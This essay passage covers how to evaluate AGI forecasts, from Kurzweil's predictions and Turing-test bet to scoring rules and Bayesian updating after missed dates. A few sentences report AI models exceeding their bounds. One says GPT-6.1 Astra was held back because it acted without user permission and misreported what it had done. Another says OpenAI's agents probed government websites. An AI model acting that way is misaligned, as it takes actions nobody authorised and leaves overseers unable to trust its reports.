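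The defence is hard to test because nobody knows what score an ordinary forecaster would have got. Armstrong's readers could not agree on a baseline. A random guess about technology is almost always wrong, but a forecaster can raise their score by adding safe predictions. Armstrong's volunteers, for example, judged Kurzweil's most accurate prediction for 2019 to be that poverty would still be an issue. One reader suggested asking non-experts to mark which predictions they agree with before the outcome is known, then comparing their record with Kurzweil's.

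By Luu's strict standard, Kurzweil's 7% is roughly normal for a futurist, since Michio Kaku scored 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored about 50%, but his predictions were more modest, mostly looked five to ten years ahead, and concerned an industry he knew from the inside. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be the cautious ones, such as that the world economy would not collapse. If so, they lend little support to the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil needs only for his bold predictions.

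Another defence is that Kurzweil's predictions come true, but late. Some readers thought that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If he is always ten years early, his dates for human-level AI and the singularity become 2039 and 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they become 2059 and 2085, counting from 1999 and 2005 respectively. One reader gave the ten-year version a 15% chance and the doubling version 25%, leaving 60% for neither.

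A steady delay does not fit his forecasts about ageing. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Both rules would move that to 2021, and it had not happened by then. In 2016 he changed the date to 2029, and in 2026 RIA Novosti quoted him as expecting to solve ageing in the next five to ten years. Armstrong adds that most of the predictions stay true once they become true, so Kurzweil's score will rise with time however good or bad his method is. Sometimes the cause is unrelated to the method. For example, he predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019, which was false that year but became true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

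A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did well on speech and language software. His record on software is the most relevant to his 2029 forecast.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a pioneer of personal-computer software, $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor doubted that a computer could understand human experience and emotion well enough to pass. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

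A committee of three appoints three human judges and three human "foils", people who compete with the computer. Each judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with each of the four candidates, without knowing which is the computer, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may lie about themselves. The computer must then pass in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
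- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

Even a perfect imitation could fail under these rules by chance. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would fail the ranking test 7 times in 16, or 44% of the time. Each session has at least three trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how to combine the results. With three trials, a perfect imitation would pass the ranking test in 92% of sessions if it had to succeed only once, and in 18% if it had to succeed every time. The committee decides which rule applies. Its members are Kurzweil or his delegate, Kapor or his delegate, and a third person chosen by those two, or by the foundation if they cannot agree.

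Recent experiments have used much shorter conversations. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a test in which each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once, then decided which was which. Interrogators took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, for the human in 73% of games when researchers had told it to adopt a persona, and much less often when they hadn't. Each game lasted five minutes, so each candidate got about two and a half minutes of attention, compared with two hours under the bet.

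Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit. Only one of their 37 interrogators mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human, and on average they took more than five minutes to decide. The model was already old when the paper was published, so the result shows that time helps an interrogator but not how a current system would do. They also report a repetition of the San Diego test with 15-minute games, in which interrogators took GPT-5, again with a persona, for the human 59% of the time, which is above an even split but well below the original 73%. The two figures come from different models, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to the extra time. Each judge spends eight hours under the bet, so the rate could fall much further.

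In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed an easy victory, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he published a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was and predicted a long period of dubious claims. He judged Goostman far more strictly than he graded his own book. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 524 people have answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which is about whether Kurzweil will win his bet on the test, and they put the chance at 85%.

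Winning the bet would not prove Kurzweil right about everything he now predicts for 2029. RIA Novosti reports that he also expects AGI, meaning a computer that can do anything a human can, only better and faster. A system could hold a convincing two-hour conversation and still fail at most jobs. A win also would not confirm his reasoning, because he expected researchers to get there by reverse-engineering the brain, whereas the systems that now come closest learned from enormous amounts of text.

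### What would count as failure in 2045?

No bet or set of rules exists for the singularity. In 2005 Kurzweil described it as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He also says that people today cannot imagine life after it, which gives an observer in 2045 nothing to look for. His other descriptions are more specific, and some would be easy to check:

| Claim | What would refute it at the end of 2045 | Room for dispute |
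|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second | The price of computing | Which calculations count |
| Tiny robots in the brain's capillaries link people's minds to the cloud | Nobody has such a link | A few experimental patients might have one |
| Human intelligence grows a millionfold | Hard to say, since there is no agreed unit | Almost unlimited |

Kurzweil's past defences suggest how he might use that room. In 2005 he said that computers would disappear by 2010, embedded in clothes and surroundings, with images written directly to the retina. IEEE Spectrum points out that he was right only if he meant that small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, which phones on sale in 2005 already did. He could defend the millionfold claim in the same way. Someone who consults an AI all day already has access to far more computation than a brain provides, and Kurzweil could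 call that a merger. According to Mediafax, he believes that people have already taken the first steps towards merging with machines by leaving so much of their lives online.

The absence of AGI would be much harder to explain away. Every version of Kurzweil's singularity requires machines that at least match people, so he will have been wrong if there are none by the end of 2045, provided that AGI has a fixed definition by then. The result would be harder to judge if the world had AGI and had changed enormously, but people had not merged their brains with machines. Vinge, who defined the singularity as the creation of superhuman intelligence, could call that a success. Kurzweil has predicted a merger for two decades, so by his own account it would be a failure, though he could move the merger to a later decade, as he has done with the cure for ageing.

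## Can a probability distribution over arrival dates be shown wrong?

Kurzweil named a year, so he will have been wrong if 2029 ends and no machine has passed the Turing test. The forecaster who spread her probabilities over the whole century gave some probability to every period and 8% to AGI never arriving, so it is not obvious what could count against her.

### Popper's problem with probability

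The philosopher Karl Popper (1959) held in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a scientific theory must forbid something, so that an observation could contradict it. He admitted that probability statements fail this standard and are "impervious to strict falsification". If a coin that is claimed to be fair lands heads twenty times running, most people would drop the claim, but they would not have disproved it. A fair coin does this about once in a million attempts, and should be expected to do it eventually if the tossing goes on for long enough. Further heads would not disprove the claim either, because a fair coin can also produce a longer and rarer run.

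Popper could not accept that probability statements are therefore empty, because physicists use them to make excellent predictions. He proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the theory forbade them. They then have to choose a cut-off for "extremely improbable". For gases the choice hardly matters, because a gas contains so many molecules that making the cut-off ten times stricter barely changes the predicted pressure. Popper also limited the rule to effects that experimenters can reproduce. The molecules in a small volume of gas might briefly crowd into one part of it, but a physicist who saw this once could not repeat it and would never know whether she had made a mistake. If she could make it happen on demand, she would have to give up the probability estimate.

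Neither safeguard works for AGI, because it can arrive for the first time only once, if at all. Popper also thought at the time that a probability describes how often something happens in a long series of trials. On that view, "the chance of a five is one in six" is a claim about many throws of a die. "The chance of AGI by 2030 is 50%" has no clear meaning, because nobody can rerun the 2020s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he defended a theory in which probabilities are properties of experimental set-ups and do not depend on anyone's mind. A forecaster's 50% is a degree of belief, and Popper argued that treating probabilities as beliefs removes their connection with experience. But if a forecaster states her belief before the event, others can compare it with what happens.

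A simple version of the convention still goes wrong for AGI dates. Suppose people agree to reject any forecast that gave less than 5% to what happened. The forecaster in the table gave 3% to 2035, so they would have to reject her forecast if AGI arrived that year, just after her median. If they divided the years into days, they would have to reject it whatever day AGI arrived.

Suppose a forecaster gave 4% to AGI arriving by the end of 2027 and 12% to it arriving after 2100 or never. Critics could test her forecast by asking how much probability she gave to AGI arriving as early as it did or earlier, or as late as it did or later. If the threshold were 5%, she would fail if AGI arrived in 2027, but no delay could refute her, because the 12% is above the threshold. A low probability means little by itself, but it counts against a forecaster when someone else gave a higher probability to what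 happened.

### Scoring instead of refuting

Statisticians grade forecasts with scoring rules, formulas that turn a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no statement gives a forecaster a better expected score than stating what she believes, and strictly proper if every other statement gives her a worse one. They trace the idea back at least to 1952 and the mathematician I. J. Good, who later guessed dates for an ultraintelligent machine.

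The logarithmic score is the most useful one here. Written as a loss, so that lower is better, it is

loss = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The unit is the bit. A forecaster who gave the outcome 100% loses nothing, one who gave it 50% loses 1 bit, and each further halving costs another bit. If she gave it 0%, her loss is infinite. Metaculus uses versions of this score, according to *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum.

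To see why the score rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has a probability *q* of arriving by some date but states *p*. Her expected loss is

−*q* log₂ *p* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is proportional to (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is zero only where *p* equals *q*. The expected loss is therefore smallest when she states her real belief. If she believes 50% and says so, she expects to lose 1 bit. She expects to lose 1.7 bits if she claims 10% instead, and 2.8 bits if she claims 98% to sound decisive.

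Some rules that look natural lack this property. One such rule gives each forecaster the probability she assigned to the actual outcome, so 60% on the right answer earns 0.6 points. Someone who believed AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by a given date would expect 0.52 points for reporting 60% and 0.6 for reporting 100%. A forecaster who wanted to score well would therefore replace her distribution with a fixed date.

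Bayes factors can also compare two forecasters. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened, and it shows how far the outcome should shift an observer's trust from one to the other. This agrees with logarithmic scoring, because the difference between two logarithmic losses is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. If one forecaster's loss is one bit higher, the outcome favours the other by 2 to 1.

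### Three forecasters at the end of 2030

Suppose three people use the same definition of AGI and each give a probability that it will arrive by the end of 2030. The date-setter says 98%, forecaster A says 50% and forecaster B says 10%.

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Loss if AGI has not arrived | Loss if it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date-setter | 98% | 5.6 bits | 0.03 bits |
| A | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
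| B | 10% | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits |

B gave a 90% probability to AGI not having arrived, A gave 50% and the date-setter gave 2%. If it has not arrived, the result favours B over the date-setter by 45 to 1, but over A by only 1.8 to 1. If it has arrived, the result favours A over B by 5 to 1 and the date-setter over A by about 2 to 1.

An observer's conclusion should also depend on how much she trusted each forecaster beforehand. If she thought the date-setter and B were equally likely to be right, then after 2030 passes without AGI she should give the date-setter only about a 2% chance of being the right one of the two. If she trusted A twice as much as B, she should still trust A slightly more, by 1.1 to 1.

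The date-setter has done badly, but he has not been strictly refuted, because he allowed a 2% chance of being wrong. If he had said 100%, his loss would be infinite, and he would be refuted regardless of how his rivals did. Of these forecasts, only a fixed date given with certainty meets Popper's original standard of falsifiability.

So a distribution is testable, but a single event tests it only weakly. Forecaster A loses exactly 1 bit whatever happens, so her score on this question is informative only when compared with other people's. Even if B's 10% is exactly right, B would outscore A by only about half a bit per question, on average, on questions like this one. It would take about eight such questions, with independent outcomes, to build up odds of 20 to 1 in B's favour.

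Gneiting and Raftery average scores over many forecasts for this reason. Weather forecasters can do this every day, and they can also check their calibration by seeing whether it rains on about 10% of the days to which they gave a 10% chance. Nobody can check calibration on a single event. An AGI forecaster could add events by making shorter-range predictions from the same view, but a good record on those would be only indirect evidence about AGI.

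Scores are also directly comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions. A weather forecaster in a place with steady weather can get a better average score than a more skilful one in a place where it changes by the hour. When AI forecasters answer different questions, it is usually because they define terms differently. If A and B meant different things by AGI, the 1.8 to 1 ratio would be meaningless.

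### A loose milestone: is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

The test also works only if people agree, when the date comes, on whether AGI has arrived, and in September 2026 they did not. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, made the same complaint to Huang.

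The best evidence available came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in which a system has to explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goals without instructions, and win. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its own visible notes and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. It also reports that, with that software and at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

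ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It did not claim that Astra had met this standard. When it launched the test, it said a perfect score would not prove AGI, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. It also expects a real AGI to solve the games under the plainer conditions, where Astra scored less than two thirds of the marks.

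Other people looked at the same model and came to different verdicts.

- The research firm Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, accepted the claim. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that Forrester judged Astra on learning, collaboration and toolmaking. Its analysts conceded that the learning lasts only for a session and that the collaboration is unreliable.
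- AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet support the claim.
- Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but also suggested that it was "sort of" here.

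Much of this is a disagreement about what "AGI" means. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) separates three things that people call AGI: AI that does well-defined tasks while a person watches, AI that people can leave to work alone, and AI that surpasses everyone. According to the article, Brockman probably meant the supervised kind. OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, requiring highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. On 28 September, OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and did not always properly report what it had done. These problems suggest that people could not yet leave it to work alone.

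Suppose the three forecasters had instead set their deadline at the end of 2026, and nothing else changed by then. The result would favour the date-setter over B by 9.8 to 1 if a judge accepted Forrester's view, but B over the date-setter by 45 to 1 if the judge accepted Walsh's. The odds differ by a factor of about 440 between these verdicts on the same model, so a forecaster who can choose the definition afterwards never has to lose.

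The remedy is to write down the resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the event has happened, before anyone knows the result. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting the checkable part of any vague prediction. Their example is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040. Readers have to study his paper to learn what would count as one and, more importantly, what would not. They warn that whoever does the extracting may weaken a prediction they like or strengthen one they dislike, so the forecaster should do it.

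The Astra dispute suggests some details that good criteria need. OpenAI altered figures in its launch post after publication, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's published rate of false statements changed from 4.2% to 2% the same day, and later back to 4.2%. If a forecast depends on a company's own results, the criteria should therefore name the document and the day on which someone will read it. They should also specify the software around the model, which accounted for the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. And they should cover the case where nobody has run the test, since AGI Society found abilities for which Astra had no comparable results, and an untested ability may be present or absent.

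Sceptics can also exploit a loose definition. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped to write one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten requirements he had named in a bet. Forrester says some of those requirements are closer to superintelligence. Marcus would be at fault if he judged someone's forecast by requirements he introduced after the forecast was made. But the ten requirements are a good test for the bet itself, even if they are a poor definition of AGI.

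Strict criteria can still miss what people care about, as Ord's reply about the last 1% of remote jobs showed. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving separate distributions for several events, such as AI that does most office work under supervision and AI that does it unsupervised. She could then score badly on one and well on the other, and a dispute over which one counts as AGI would not affect either score.

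### A tail that no observation contradicts

A forecaster who has fixed her definition of AGI can still put much of her probability on dates so distant that no one alive today will be able to check them. Popper described the logic of this when he pointed out that a claim that something will happen, with no time limit, cannot be falsified, because the event may "occur as late as it pleases". "AGI will arrive one day" is such a claim. Adding a limit, as in "AGI will arrive by 2050", may make it falsifiable.

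Popper also showed that, given unlimited time, one can "explain" any regularity as an accident. If particles move at random, then after a long enough wait they will happen to move as the law of gravity requires for an entire age of the universe. He dismissed such explanations as metaphysics. A forecaster who answers every missed decade by pointing to the decades still to come is also relying on unlimited time.

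But a distribution contains many limited claims besides the unlimited one, and rival forecasts can be tested against each other on those. For example, the forecaster in the table can be compared with one who gives AGI a 1% chance in each year from 2027 to 2126.

| What happens | Table forecaster gave it | Even spread gave it | Result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2029 | 9% | 1% | Table forecaster, 9 to 1 |
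| No AGI by the end of 2030 | 72% | 96% | Even spread, 1.3 to 1 |
| No AGI by the end of 2050 | 23% | 76% | Even spread, 3.3 to 1 |

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2050, a forecaster whose distribution has a long tail hasn't been refuted, but she has done worse than a rival who put more probability on later dates. The rival does worse if AGI comes early, because probabilities must add up to 100% and whatever he puts on the far future leaves less for nearer dates.

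However, waiting is a slow way to test a forecaster. Twenty-four years without AGI would favour the even spread over the table forecaster by only 3.3 to 1, whereas an arrival in 2029 would favour the table forecaster by 9 to 1. An arrival is informative because it picks out one year from many, while nearly every forecaster had allowed for each year without AGI.

Part of the tail still can't be tested. The forecaster in the table gave 4% to AGI after 2100 and 8% to never. Someone who agreed with her on every year up to 2100 but put the whole 12% on never would get the same score throughout this century. It makes sense to give neither of them credit for how they split the 12%, and to avoid statistics that depend on the split, such as the mean arrival date.

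### Forecasts with an escape clause

Many forecasts apply only if some condition holds. In 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues decided that their forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. Some of them had already been assuming this, although their documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns. They thought a conditional forecast would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

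Armstrong and Sotala count "if A, then B will happen" as a valid prediction because it narrows down what someone who believes it should expect. But if A turns out to be false, the conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong, like a bet that the parties call off.

The condition, "as fast as is technically feasible", may already have failed in 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents had probed American government websites, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that AI executives were jointly calling for a slowdown. Taken literally, the condition was no longer true of at least one leading company. It may never have been true of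 any company, since each could have bought more chips or skipped some safety tests. If any such shortfall cancels the forecast, a missed date can never show that the forecast was wrong.

One reply is to measure the interruption. A two-week pause might excuse a forecast if AGI arrives two weeks late, or somewhat later if the pause disrupted other work, but not if AGI arrives five years late. A forecaster can state how much delay each month of pause would add, so that readers can shift her distribution later by that amount and continue scoring it.

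Another is for the forecaster to give a probability to the condition itself. Suppose that A thinks there is a 70% chance of no major slowdown before the end of 2030. She gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. Her overall probability is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41

or 41%. If there is a slowdown and no AGI, she gave that combination 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, and loses about 2 bits. A rival who agreed with her about everything except the slowdown, to which he gave only 10%, gave the same combination 8% and loses 3.6. The event that would have cancelled both conditional forecasts now favours her by 3 to 1.

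She also has to decide which interruptions count as slowdowns. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions. If AGI means a system that people can leave to work alone, that unreliability was a sign that the company had not yet built one, and the forecaster should count the delay as evidence about the technology rather than as an outside interruption. If AGI means a system that does the work under supervision, the company may have had it and chosen not to sell it. A delayed release need not delay AGI if the forecast is about what a laboratory has built.

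A warning is also harder to show wrong, because the forecaster hopes that people will act on it and make it false. The birth rate later fell by about half, so von Foerster could have claimed that his call for fewer births worked, but the fall alone does not show that his article contributed.

A warning like this can be treated as two conditional forecasts, one for if people act on it and one for if they don't. Suppose a warner gives AGI an 80% chance by 2030 if developers carry on as they are, and 10% if governments impose a long pause. A sceptic gives it 10% and 5%. If 2030 ends without AGI and there was no pause, the result favours the sceptic by 4.5 to 1, since he gave that outcome a 90% chance and she gave it 20%. If there was a pause, he gave it 95% and she gave it 90%, so the result does little to show whether she was right or wrong.

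## How should a forecast change when the date passes and AGI has not arrived?

When a deadline passes without AGI, scoring rules show which forecaster did better, but each forecaster still has to decide what to believe next. If she gave a probability distribution over arrival dates, it already implies what she should believe if AGI has not arrived by any given date. A forecaster who was certain of 2029 has no such guidance in 2030.

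### Delete and rescale

The forecaster deletes the probability she gave to dates that have gone by, then divides what remains by its total so that it adds up to 100% again. If *S*(*s*) is the probability she originally gave to AGI not having arrived by time *s*, and *p* is the probability she gave to some later period, her new probability for that period is

*p* / *S*(*s*)

Bayes' rule gives the update, with "no AGI yet" as the evidence. AGI would be absent in 2030 whether it was going to arrive in 2040, in 2060 or never, so its absence doesn't favour any of the remaining possibilities over another. If 2040 was twice as likely as 2060 before 2030 passed, it is still twice as likely.

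The forecaster from the earlier table gave a 28% chance to AGI arriving by the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, the remaining 72% of her probability becomes the new total, so the 7% she gave to 2031 rises to 7/72, or 9.7%. The table below updates her forecast each year, assuming that she spread her probability for 2036–2040 evenly and learns nothing except that AGI has not arrived.

| No AGI by the end of | Median date | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2050 | Chance in the next year | Never |
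|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (original forecast) | End of 2034 | 28% | 77% | 4% | 8% |
| 2027 | Late 2035 | 25% | 76% | 7% | 8% |
| 2028 | Early 2037 | 19% | 74% | 10% | 9% |
| 2029 | Late 2038 | 10% | 71% | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | Mid-2040 | 0% | 68% | 10% | 11% |

After four years without AGI, the forecaster's median arrival date is about five and a half years later. She is less confident that AGI will arrive by 2050, but she thinks it is more likely to arrive in the next twelve months than she did at the start.

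When people wait for something that may not happen, the chance that it ever happens often falls while the chance that it happens soon rises. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives the example of a tourist at a bus stop at 11:30 at night. Buses come every half hour, but only 60% of routes run this late. The probability can be split into ten equal parts, with six for the five-minute intervals before midnight and four for a route that has stopped running. Each interval without a bus removes one part. At 11:45, three of the remaining seven parts are intervals, so the chance of a bus by midnight has fallen from 60% to 43%, while the chance of one in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 14%. At 11:55, both are 20%.

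In general, if there are *n* equally likely intervals and the bus had a probability *L* of coming at all, then after *i* empty intervals

chance that it still comes = *L*(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *iL*)

chance that it comes in the next interval = *L* / (*n* − *iL*)

The first formula falls as *i* grows and the second rises. Falk and colleagues report that a geneticist felt both effects one morning while waiting for a call that his dean might make between ten and eleven. By half past ten he rightly doubted that the dean would ring, but he also rightly grew more nervous about sedating each new bottle of flies, because they would wake up and escape if the phone interrupted him.

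Most people find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the bus problem and a matching one about a letter that was probably in a desk with eight drawers. No student got a full set of numbers right, and only 12 got both directions right. In two-thirds of the answers, students kept either the overall chance or the chance per interval fixed. One wrote that the probability of the letter being in the desk "is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues suggest that students saw the 80% as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it described their own knowledge. They also think the students had overlearned the lesson that past coin tosses don't affect the next one. A diagram of the desk helped a third of a new group solve the drawer problem, but none of them could then solve the bus problem.

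The students were answering hypothetical questions, so their answers don't show how professional forecasters behave. But someone who in 2026 gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2050, and in 2030 still says 77% without any news to justify it, is making the same mistake as the student with the desk.

### Equal medians, unequal delays

How far the median should move depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose three forecasters are sure that AGI will come eventually, and all have a median ten years from now.

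- The even forecaster spreads her probability equally over the next twenty years.
- The constant forecaster thinks that in any year that begins without AGI, the chance of its arriving is the same, about 6.7%.
- The heavy-tailed forecaster gives a probability of 10/(10 + *t*) to AGI still being absent after *t* years. She gives 9% to the next year alone, but also 9% to a wait of more than a century.

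Suppose five years pass without AGI. The even forecaster has fifteen equally likely years left, so her median is now halfway through them, at year 12.5. The constant forecaster is in the same position as when she started, so her median is again ten years away, in year 15. The heavy-tailed forecaster had given a probability of 10/15, or two-thirds, to a wait of at least five years. Her new median is where 10/(10 + *t*) falls to half of that, or one-third, which happens in year 20.

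| Years waited | Even | Constant | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 25 | 40 |

The figures are median dates, in years from the start. For each year of waiting, the date moves later by half a year, one year or two years, depending on the forecaster. The three forecasters gave similar probabilities to five years without AGI (75%, 71% and 67%), so those five years are little evidence for any one of them over the others. Someone who knows only that a median has moved by ten years in five cannot tell whether the forecaster overreacted.

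The same patterns appear in studies of how long things last. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) contrasts "memoryless" extinction, where a species' chance of dying out does not depend on its age, with a power law, where its chance of surviving improves with age. Lindy's law is the related observation that technologies that have lasted a long time tend to last a long time more. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns signals from alien civilisations, derives a power law from the assumption that expected remaining life is proportional to age. The heavy-tailed forecaster reasons about AGI in much the same way, since each year without it adds a year to the wait she still expects.

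Biologists can plot the lifespans of many species to see how the chance of extinction changes with age. AGI has not arrived even once, so forecasters have to justify their assumptions about how its yearly chance changes. A constant yearly chance suits events that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state. It suits a technology less well if engineers must complete several stages in order. If someone expects AGI between 2032 and 2035, and no earlier, its absence in 2028 gives her no reason to change her forecast, and neither she nor her critics can cite it as evidence. But if 2035 ends without AGI, she should scale up whatever small probability she gave to later dates until it totals 100%.

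A forecaster who gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year can say "ten years away" every year until it arrives without making an error of reasoning. A constant yearly chance of 3.4%, for example, always puts the median twenty years away. A receding date, like the one in the predictions collected since 1950, is therefore not in itself evidence of irrationality.

But a forecaster earns no credit for a date that keeps receding. If twenty years pass without AGI, the constant forecaster will have given that outcome only a 25% probability. A rival with a constant yearly chance and a median of fifty years will have given it 76%, so the result favours him by 3 to 1. Keeping her median ten years away also requires her to be certain that AGI will come and that 6.7% is the right yearly chance. Falk and colleagues consider a tourist waiting for a bus on a route that may have stopped running. If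 the route is running, buses arrive at random, averaging one every half hour. The longer she waits, the less likely it is that the route is running, so the chance of a bus in the next five minutes falls, as does the chance of one that night. A forecaster with similar doubts about AGI should move her median later by more than a year for each year of waiting, unless she gets encouraging news. If she has put AGI the same number of years away for decades, she may have moved her date too little.

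### Losing trust in a fast model

Doubt about the yearly chance usually takes the form of doubt between theories. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two models of AI progress, each with a constant yearly chance. The fast model has a median of 3 years and the slow one a median of 30. Her combined median is the time *t* at which

½ × 2^(−*t*/3) + ½ × 2^(−*t*/30) = ½

which is about 7.8 years.

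Six years pass without AGI. The chance of this was 25% under the fast model, because six years is two halvings, and 87% under the slow model. Multiplying each by its starting weight of 50% gives 12.5% and 43.5%, so the fast model's share of the total is 12.5/56, or about 22%. Her median is now about 25 years from the start, more than 17 years later than before, because it used to depend mainly on the fast model and now depends mainly on the slow one.

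Another forecaster began with full trust in the fast model and keeps it. She always expects AGI within three years.

| Years waited | Doubter's trust in the fast model | Doubter's median date | Believer's median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.8 | 3 |
| 6 | 22% | 25 | 9 |
| 12 | 8% | 39 | 15 |
| 18 | 2% | 47 | 21 |

The believer derives each of her dates correctly from her model, but she never counts the waiting as evidence against the model itself. After 18 years without AGI, the evidence favours the slow model by 42 to 1. If she had strong independent grounds for the fast model, she can reasonably keep believing it for a while. With starting odds of 99 to 1 in its favour, she should still give it a probability of 97% after 6 years, but only 70% after 18. If she won't lower that probability at all, she has been treating her model as certain.

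*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) compares the history of AI to tossing a coin of unknown bias once a year, with AI arriving when the coin lands heads. By 2012, there had been 56 tosses since the Dartmouth conference, all of them tails. The probability of that is 10⁻⁵⁶ if the chance of AI is 90% a year, 0.3% if it is 10%, and 57% if it is 1%. The absence of AI by 2012 is therefore strong evidence against coins that would have produced it quickly, but it barely helps to tell a coin that takes 200 years on average from one that takes two million.

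How much a forecast should change depends on the year from which we start counting. Muehlhauser and Salamon mention 2008, the year of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, as an alternative to 1956. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in each of the four years from 2008 to 2012, there was a 66% chance that it would not arrive in any of them. They offered this model only as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence.

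A forecaster who believes AGI arrives at a constant rate, but is unsure what that rate is, will have a heavy-tailed distribution. If her belief about the rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 a year, averaging over the possible rates gives a probability of 10/(10 + *t*) that AGI has not arrived after *t* years. Her forecast date moves back so fast because she shifts towards lower rates the longer she waits.

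Years may also be the wrong unit for counting failed attempts to build AGI. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, considers what someone should believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956 and told each year only that AGI did not exist yet, how many researchers had worked on AI and how much computing they had used. A year in which thousands of people work on AI with enormous computers is a more serious attempt than a year in the 1960s, so failing to reach AGI that year should count for more.

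Measuring effort instead of time can greatly change the forecast. Suppose that the total effort ever spent on AI doubles every five years, and that a forecaster applies the heavy-tailed curve to effort. Once the total is large, she thinks there is an even chance that AGI will arrive before it doubles again. Her median therefore stays about five years away while the doubling continues. If spending stopped growing, her median would jump to about seven years away, and the median date would then move two years later for every year that passed. Two people can therefore agree that AGI has taken longer than expected but disagree about how much that matters, because they measure the delay in different units.

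### Which revisions can a forecaster foresee?

If a forecaster already knows that she will probably lower her estimate next year, it may seem that she ought to lower it now. The principle behind this thought is conservation of expected evidence, which Yudkowsky named and explained in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation. For a hypothesis *H* and a possible observation *E*,

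P(*H*) = P(*H* given *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* given not *E*) × P(not *E*)

The left side is what the forecaster believes today. The right side is the average of what she would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks that result is. If the two differ, she is ignoring something she already knows.

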